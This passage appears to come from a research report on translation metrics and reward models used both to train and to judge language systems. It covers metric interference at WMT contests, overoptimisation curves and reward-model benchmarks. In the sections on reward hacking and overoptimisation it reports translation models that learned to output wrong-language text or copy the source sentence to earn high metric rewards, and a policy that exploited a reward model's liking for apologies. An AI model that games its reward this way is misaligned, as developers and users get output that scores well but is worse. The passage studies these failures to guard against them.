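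BLEU is also fast, almost free, and reproducible. Anyone with the same output, references and settings gets the same number, and since 2018 a tool called SacreBLEU has fixed the settings and printed a signature that records them. The formula has hardly changed since 2002, whereas COMET has different versions, two of which the 2022 contest ranked separately. BLEU's stable formula makes it possible to compare new systems with old results, but only if the earlier researchers recorded their settings, and many did not. The objections to BLEU matter much less when a developer is checking whether today's version of a system is better than yesterday's, because both versions share most of the same biases. Callison-Burch and colleagues accept this use, as does Reiter.

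The counts by Marie and colleagues end in 2020, so they can't show whether the organisers' appeal changed what authors report. DiIanni and Deutsch still used BLEU in 2025, as an old baseline for newer metrics to beat, when they compared metrics on WMT's 2024 data.

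## Learned translation metrics used as both reward and referee

The metrics that beat BLEU in WMT's 2022 contest are neural networks that learn to predict how a person would rate a translation. The two best-known families are COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and MetricX, from Google. Both began as metrics for comparing systems and are still used that way, but developers have since adopted them as training signals too.

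Researchers build COMET from XLM-RoBERTa, a network already trained on text in about a hundred languages. It converts the source text, the machine's translation and a human reference translation into lists of numbers, and a small extra network converts those into one score. Training adjusts the weights to bring that score closer to a human rating of the translation. Google trains MetricX in much the same way. Its score, from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), estimates the error points that a professional would deduct under a scheme called MQM, which usually deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Some learned metrics, such as COMET-Kiwi, need no reference translation, so developers can use them on text that no human has translated.

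Most of the ratings come from WMT's yearly contests, and the ratings that test one generation of metrics also help to train the next. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, for example, built MetricX-25 by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 model on public WMT data (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). Because the translation systems change every year, each new test also includes translations from systems that developers have optimised against earlier metrics. This is close to the trial-level evidence that medical researchers want for a surrogate endpoint, though nobody chooses at random which systems will be optimised against a metric.

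### Using a metric to build a system

The mildest use of a learned metric in training is to filter the data. WMT's organisers encouraged this in 2025 by publishing COMET-Kiwi scores for the training texts they recommended. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested how filtering affects evaluation. They fine-tuned a small model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, selecting them either at random or by the highest scores on one of three metrics. The table shows the resulting models' scores for English to Chinese translation. The last column gives chrF, an older metric that counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

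| Training data selected by | COMET-Kiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 | 24.36 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 | 24.04 |

Almost every score was better than with random selection, so filtering probably helped. But each learned metric gave its best score to the model whose data it had selected, which makes it hard to tell which filter was best.

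A metric can also choose among finished translations. The usual method, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, works like this:

1. The system produces a pool of candidate translations of one text by random sampling. Pombal and colleagues used 20.
2. The program takes one candidate and scores it with the metric against each of the others, as if each were a human reference.
3. It averages those scores.
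4. It repeats this for every candidate, which takes 20 × 19 = 380 comparisons, and outputs the one with the highest average.

Suppose there are three candidate translations, A, B and C. A scores 0.8 against B and 0.7 against C, while B and C score 0.4 against each other. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.55 for C, so the program outputs A. The system samples translations in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, so a candidate's average score estimates how well it would score against a plausible correct translation. The "risk" in minimum Bayes risk decoding is the expected loss of score.

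The third use of learned metrics is as a reward in reinforcement learning. Google had earlier used a variant of BLEU this way. A metric that needs no reference translation makes such training possible even for languages with few human translations.

### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues call it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when the metric influences the system's weights through training data or rewards. They expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and found that it did in their experiments with MBR decoding and filtering.

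The main MBR experiment used Tower-v2, an Unbabel model with 7 billion weights, to translate WMT's 2023 English–Chinese test set. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. BLEURT is another learned metric.

| Translations chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
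| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered their chrF score by 3.48. For ordinary systems, a COMET gain of that size would mean that people preferred the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that an overestimate here. The lower chrF score doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF, like BLEU, penalises unexpected wording. Earlier human evaluations also found that MBR decoding with learned metrics improves translations. Some of the COMET gain probably reflects better translations, but these scores aren't enough to tell how much.

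Pombal and colleagues then compared the metrics on single passages. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of passages. When they instead used COMET to choose translations, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of passages, and COMET rose while chrF fell for roughly a third. They found the same kind of distortion when comparing COMET with human ratings from WMT 2024. They analysed English–Chinese in most detail because these effects are strongest there.

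Researchers who know about this problem often evaluate with a different metric from the one they optimised. That works only if the two metrics make different mistakes, and learned metrics tend to have similar architectures and training data. COMET and BLEURT scores for single translations correlate at 0.75.

A simple model shows how the bias carries over from one metric to the other. Suppose each metric's score is the sum of three independent parts with equal spread: real quality, a bias that both metrics share, and an error specific to that metric. If a program selects translations that score 3 points higher on the first metric, on average one point comes from each part. The second metric then rises by 2 points, one for quality and one for the shared bias. Real quality has risen by only 1 point, so the second metric overstates the improvement by a factor of two, compared with three for the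 first.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates the score COMET would have given a translation if the system's developers hadn't used COMET. They take translations from a system that no metric has influenced and train a regression model to predict COMET's score from the scores of several other metrics. They then apply the regression to the optimised system's translations. If COMET's score is much higher than the regression predicts, the correction removes the excess. The method doesn't require human ratings, but the evaluator has to know which metric the developers used.

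They tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2, which had used COMET for MBR decoding at WMT 2024. It came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgement. They measured success by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the metric and the human ratings favour one system over the other in each pair. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1.

| Metric | All comparisons with Tower-v2 | Comparisons with the strongest rivals |
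| --- | --- | --- |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching to MetricX worked slightly worse than keeping the metric that had interfered. The correction made almost no difference overall, though it helped a little in comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, where accurate ranking matters most. One variant of MintAdjust reached 0.8656 over all comparisons, but it was the best of 18 variants tried on the same test data, so some of that gain may be luck.

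### The 2025 contest

WMT 2025 was a natural experiment on a larger scale, because people rated systems optimised against learned metrics alongside systems that were not. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports 60 systems, 36 submitted by participants and 24 added by the organisers. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and others had trained on metric scores.

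The WMT25 organisers couldn't afford human ratings for every translation system, so they used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to select about 18 systems per language pair for human rating. For most pairs, AutoRank averaged five scores, from COMET-Kiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and two judge models (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A) that followed a grading prompt called GEMBA-ESA. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that optimising systems for these metrics could inflate the results. They had included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce that bias, but some participants had used it directly as a reward in training.

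Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion weights based on Tencent's Hunyuan, came first on AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it using reinforcement learning with two rewards, xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA score from DeepSeek V3. AutoRank included scores closely related to both rewards, though not identical to either.

Human judges ranked it lower in most of the 16 pairs they evaluated. The ranks below count the human reference translation as an entry, and a range means the judges' scores didn't separate the systems.

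| Translation from English into | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its human score (0–100) | Score of the best other machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The organisers say only that the discrepancy "may be due" to the rewards. The individual English–Czech scores support that explanation. People preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Shy-hunyuan-MT did better on xCOMET (0.639 against 0.574), COMET-Kiwi (0.658 against 0.633) and MetricX (5.5 error points against 6.2). MetricX comes from a different company and had not been a reward, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead on it looks like the shared bias that Pombal and colleagues describe. Both judge models put Gemini ahead, though Command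 A did so by only 0.1 points. AutoRank averaged the five scores, so the three learned metrics outweighed the two judge models.

The Egyptian Arabic results are weaker evidence of interference. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and several others that did well on AutoRank also had human scores below 4. Metrics that don't take the target language into account would miss this error whether or not anyone had optimised for them.

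Other entries followed the same pattern as Shy-hunyuan-MT. For English–Italian, Laniqo, which used MBR decoding and quality estimation, scored 7.6 on AutoRank, where 1 is best, while an ordinary version of Gemma 3 scored 15.5. Judges gave the two almost identical scores, 53.4 for Laniqo and 53.6 for Gemma. But optimisation doesn't always inflate a system's AutoRank position. Algharb used the same two methods as Laniqo, and judges ranked it first for English–Chinese, although AutoRank had placed Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead of it.

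Shy-hunyuan-MT was also a very good system for its size. It was the best entry for 10 language pairs in the constrained category, which is for open models with at most 20 billion weights. It shared the top ranks for Korean with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation, and it beat GPT-4.1 for Czech and Russian. Optimising against metrics may therefore have improved it, though by less than the metrics indicated. The contest didn't test this, because judges didn't rate a version from before reinforcement learning.

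Human judges could correct AutoRank only where they rated the translations. The automatic ranking remained the official result for systems not selected for human evaluation, and 15 other language pairs had no human evaluation.

### Reward hacking by translation models

At WMT 2025, the metrics gave mostly good translations scores that were too high. Reinforcement learning can also train a model to produce output that isn't a translation but still gets a high reward, which is called reward hacking.

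In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained models on text without reference translations and studied how learned metrics can give good scores to bad translations. In one example, an English sentence about safety in gymnastics was supposed to be translated into Chinese. xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100. MetricX gave only 2.05 error points, fewer than it gave the Korean translation, to a Chinese version that added a claim that athletes did not have to worry about safety. In some language pairs, training on such scores made the problem worse until the model just repeated the source sentence.

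These blind spots differ between metrics, so a developer can't assume that a check on one metric applies to another. When WMT's 2025 organisers tested COMET-Kiwi on copied source text, the metric gave it an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.55 for human reference translations.

Liu and colleagues kept MetricX as the main reward and added two checks. The first matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, which penalises both omissions and additions. The second identifies the language of the output and gives the worst possible reward if the language is wrong. Word matching can reward words copied from the source, and the resulting mixture of languages sometimes got past the language check, so they added a program that detects mixed-language passages and removes them before the other checks.

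The trained models outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, over 1,414 language directions. MetricX was both a reward and an evaluation metric, so its scores alone would be weak evidence. Liu and colleagues also used a BLEU variant, a Gemini judge and human ratings. They gave any output in the wrong language the neural metrics' minimum score.

The 2026 paper *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* uses a simpler safeguard, taking half the reward from COMET-Kiwi and half from LaBSE, which measures whether sentences in different languages have similar meanings. LaBSE is meant to catch fluent translations that depart from the source. Over 5,060 translations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.53, so each provided information the other did not. But those translations were produced before the models had this training, and optimisation may lead to errors that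 both metrics miss.

### The 2026 contest

For its next contest, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking. The organisers might still drop the worst unconstrained systems if there were too many entries. To make the work affordable, they planned to choose dynamically which translations people would compare. They seem to have done this, since *North Small Translate* (2026) cites their findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

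Human raters can miss errors too. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists re-evaluated English–Russian translations from WMT 2024 without time pressure. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters, and marked about seven times as many errors. On the same sample, WMT's ratings showed no statistically significant differences among seven of the eight translations, whereas the linguists' scores separated the eight into seven distinct groups. The Tower system, which had used COMET to choose its outputs, fell from second place to fourth. Hurried ratings may therefore miss some of the harm from metric interference, and any metric trained on them can reproduce their errors.

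The 2026 metric results were a setback for the older learned metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the organisers' figures for eight language pairs. The segment-level column shows how well differences in a metric's scores for the same passage correlate with differences in human scores, and the system-level column shows soft pairwise accuracy.

| Metric | Type | Segment level | System level | Average |
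| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Judge model | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | BLEU variant | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Learned | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |

The BLEU variant did better than xCOMET-XXL, the metric that Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained on a year earlier. Widespread optimisation against learned metrics would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes, and the figures don't show which were responsible. The contest had new instructions about style and format, the passages were longer than the sentences on which researchers usually validate these metrics, and the organisers encouraged translators to prepare references by correcting machine output.

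Developers have begun to use judge models in the same two roles. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and submitted the winners. Tencent built TransRubric both to measure progress and to guide the development of its own models. Its judge models mark and score translation errors.

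With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric averaged 0.832 on WMT's 2026 data, slightly above the best official entry. But Tencent used two other judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to score its own models and their rivals. It validated that pair separately on only 651 translations between Chinese and English, where the pair matched expert preferences 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the average annotator. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode had the highest TransRubric average of all the models Tencent compared, but it came fourth with a judge from OpenAI.

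## Reward-model scores: from training reward to measure of quality

Developers built reward models as a training signal, because paying people to rate every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning would be too expensive. Researchers then began to report reward-model scores as results, in place of human judgement. COMET and MetricX changed roles in the opposite order, starting as evaluation metrics and later becoming training rewards.

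### What a reward score means

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. It learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. To turn these choices into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

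P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is the negative natural log of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. This loss is the same log loss used in pretraining, applied to a choice between two answers instead of among all possible tokens.

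| Difference in score | Predicted preference for the higher-scored answer | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if the person chose the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Only the difference between two scores affects the loss. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Both answers in a comparison also respond to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't establish how scores on different prompts relate. If a chatbot averages 3 on cooking questions and 1 on legal ones, that isn't evidence that it answers cooking questions better. The unit also depends on the annotators, because the same gap in quality produces a smaller difference in score if they often disagree.

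Researchers set the zero point of reward-model scores by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 0 is the language model's average score before optimisation. Average scores from two companies' reward models are therefore not comparable, though two systems can be compared using the same reward model and the same prompts. Even then, the scores are only predictions of what people would prefer.

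### Optimising summaries against a reward model and against ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues worked at OpenAI and trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The usual metric for summaries was ROUGE, a relative of BLEU that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. The OpenAI team collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and used reinforcement learning to raise its scores. They also subtracted a penalty:

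reward = reward-model score − β × ln(probability of the summary under the trained model / its probability under the starting model)

The penalty is large for summaries that the starting model would rarely have written, since the reward model was trained on few like them. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one model's behaviour differs from another's.

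Human judges preferred the finished 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference rate for the 6.7-billion-weight version by about 5 points, to around 65%.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how optimising against the reward model affected the quality of summaries. Using an early version of the reward model, they trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties, which allowed more optimisation, and had people compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, human preference fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.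 ROUGE did worse in a similar test, in which the team generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the best score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used any of their reward models.

ROUGE also became less useful for evaluation as the systems improved. It matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, the level of chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The probability that an imitation-trained model assigned to each summary, a measure closely related to perplexity, did no better. The reward models still matched people's preferences 62% of the time on these summaries, which was a good reason to use a reward model as a metric, even on systems trained with one.

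It had a known bias toward longer summaries, though. The team asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

### Reward as a reported result

Meta's report on its language model *Llama 2* (2023) describes using reward-model scores to evaluate the model as well as to train it. Human evaluation was too slow and expensive to repeat for every version, so Meta's researchers used the scores as a metric and had people evaluate only the major versions. They first validated the scores by asking three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale, and found that the scores matched these ratings well.

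The Llama 2 developers also quoted Goodhart's law and took two precautions. They consulted a second, more general reward model in case the main one drifted away from human preferences. They also presented the chat model's progress twice, once with their own reward model as judge and once with GPT-4, warning that their own model might favour Llama 2. The win rate was lower with GPT-4 as judge, but still exceeded 60% for the latest version.

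Not every paper ends with human evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes a way to train against a reward model without overoptimising. In one experiment, the evidence that the method works is that both the training reward and a "gold" reward kept rising. The gold reward came from a second, larger reward model, which the researchers trained partly on 20,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. Accepting this result means trusting that GPT-4 labels comparisons as a person would, that the gold model learned those labels, and that it still scores text accurately when the text comes from a newly optimised system.

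Researchers use such designs mainly because human feedback is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a gold model lets them study overoptimisation without that expense. It also says that human preferences are like a reward model far larger than anything developers can train, so having a small reward model imitate a large one simulates the real problem.

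### Overoptimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this arrangement in 2022. Human comparisons were too expensive for the many precise measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels to serve as proxies for the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

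They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model's weights alone. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure the amount of optimisation they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model. For best-of-n sampling, it follows directly from n:

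KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β measures how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, it peaks at a distance of 2.5 and returns to zero at 5.

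| Candidates per prompt (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, sampling 16 candidates per prompt gives about 80% of the possible gain. The gold score would fall back to zero only at about 200 billion candidates, so best-of-n sampling could hardly lose the whole gain.

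Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at 2.7 and the curve returns to zero at 7.4. The distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning changes much about a model that doesn't affect its score. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed a greater distance both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise.

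The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and so a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had only the same effect as stopping earlier.

Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, since selecting on ordinary random noise would slow the rise but not reverse it. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example from a later system, whose reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. Reinforcement learning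 exploited this.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Once the divergence passes that logarithm, further optimisation helps little or does harm. By the simplest version of the formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 11%.

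### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

A gold model lets researchers label as many answers as they like and know the "true" score of each, so it is well suited to studying how errors grow when one model imitates another. But the measurement doesn't include people's actual preferences, an omission that Gao, Schulman and Hilton call their main limitation. Annotators may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and a gold model trained on their choices will reward the same answers.

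They also warn that reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and its proxy both overrate long answers, longer answers will raise both scores and the experiment will record an improvement. The gold score could therefore keep rising after people have begun to prefer the less optimised model. Shared bias also inflated MetricX scores at WMT 2025 for systems trained on other metrics.

Studies with human raters confirm the general shape of the curve. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the rise and fall. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that, for models that follow general instructions, people's preference for the models' answers also increased and then declined as the reward grew.

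The same project showed that an artificial judge can hide the effect. When GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences, the decline disappeared, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, a result that strongly contradicted the human data. The decline returned once the researchers added random errors to the artificial labels and simulated 13 different annotators. They suspect that people's inconsistency worsens overoptimisation by degrading the reward model. The 2022 gold model was perfectly consistent, so its curves may understate overoptimisation in real training.

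Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the human curve before anyone optimises anything. Their method needs a set of outputs that several people have rated. They calculate what would happen to the average human rating if outputs with higher proxy scores became gradually more common. For small changes, the result is:

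gain in human rating ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

With d = √KL, this has the same form as the best-of-n formula. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the spread of the human ratings. B depends on the quality of outputs with extreme proxy scores. Two proxies can therefore correlate equally well with human ratings, which is the usual evidence for a metric, but differ in how soon optimising them stops helping.

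Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs in several collections of summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gain on the rest. Predictions using both terms were more accurate than those using A alone. But they checked the predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 that the best-of-n formula gives for choosing the better of two answers. In their one experiment with actual training, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave, and they measured it with another reward model rather than with human judgments.

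### Benchmarks for reward models

As developers came to depend on reward models, they needed a way to choose between them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for this. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, on topics such as chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model's accuracy is the share of items on which it scores the better answer higher. This is meta-evaluation at the level of single outputs, and it doesn't test what happens when someone trains a language model on the scores.

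Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran that test with human voters. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models each picked a preferred and a rejected answer for every prompt. The researchers then trained nine copies of the language model, one on each reward model's choices, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. The scores below have margins of error of about 10 points.

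| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the trained model |
| --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (original model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

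Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement. The best one added 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original model. Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse trained models. The benchmark no longer helped to choose among good reward models, but it may still have been useful for weeding out bad ones, since all nine had scored near the top.

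Frick and colleagues offered their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, as a replacement. It combines 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena with questions that have checkable answers. Its best measures correlated at 0.77 with the trained models' Arena results. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted those results better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because models learn to exploit any weak spot during training.

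There are several reasons to be cautious about the 0.77 correlation. It is based on only nine models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found it after comparing 12 metrics across 12 domains. Arena users cast both the benchmark's votes and the final votes, so the result may not carry over to other groups of people. Several of the researchers had also helped build the Athene models that ranked first, although users voted without knowing which model was which.

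*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original benchmark. A reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, mostly on new prompts from real users, and typical scores are about 20 points lower than on the original. To check whether the benchmark predicts usefulness, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. RewardBench 2 scores correlated with the results at 0.87.

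The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a language model that started with an average test score of 54.1. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the language model's average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. Some of these had started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than the language model had, and others had learned from different prompts.

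Best-of-n sampling resembles the benchmark because in both, the reward model chooses among finished answers from a fixed source, whereas reinforcement learning changes the source. Malik and colleagues conclude that high benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe in their own training setup instead of downloading the top-scoring model.

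### More accurate judges and worse-trained models

Work from 2026 has found clearer cases in which a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks does not predict its usefulness for training. Several involve generative reward models, which write a verdict in words, often after some reasoning, instead of outputting a number. *R-Align* (2026) compares two with similar scores on three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same small language model. Scores on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B, even though the reward climbed steadily in both runs.

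In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of five sizes to choose the better of two stories. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when each judge supplied the preferences for training a writer model, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons.

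In the main experiment, the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end, while the writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Partly trained versions of the reasoning judge were less accurate than the finished version but could also produce better writers.

These ratings again come from a gold model rather than from readers. The model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. Like the verdict-only judges, it gave verdicts without reasoning and was trained in the same way, so it may share preferences with them that real readers don't have. Raychev and colleagues say that their ranking depends on this reference. A smaller check with a different judge model was inconclusive.

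*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains part of the gap. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some mistakes do no harm in training and a few help. For example, misjudging answers that the language model never writes does not harm its training. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it would do. These usually predict the results of training better, though the correlation can still be weak.

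A developer who wants to know whether a reward model is good for training a particular system therefore still has to train the system with it and have people judge the result. Benchmarks were meant to avoid this slow and expensive process.

### Metrics and reward models as separate fields

Evaluation researchers have dealt with many of these problems before. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Sebastian Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, judging the quality of a text, but that the people who build them rarely read each other's work. He collected up to 300 papers per year from each field for 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" and "reward". Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work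 on rewards and reinforcement learning. Keywords sort papers only roughly, but the pattern was stable over the years.

To show what reward-model researchers might be missing, Gehrmann tested an old translation metric, the 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi (550 million weights), on the difficult cases in a benchmark for reward models. The task was to identify which of two translations people had rated higher. The benchmark's creators had concluded that models needed more sophisticated mechanisms for such cases, but had not tested any translation metrics. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

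| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMET-Kiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

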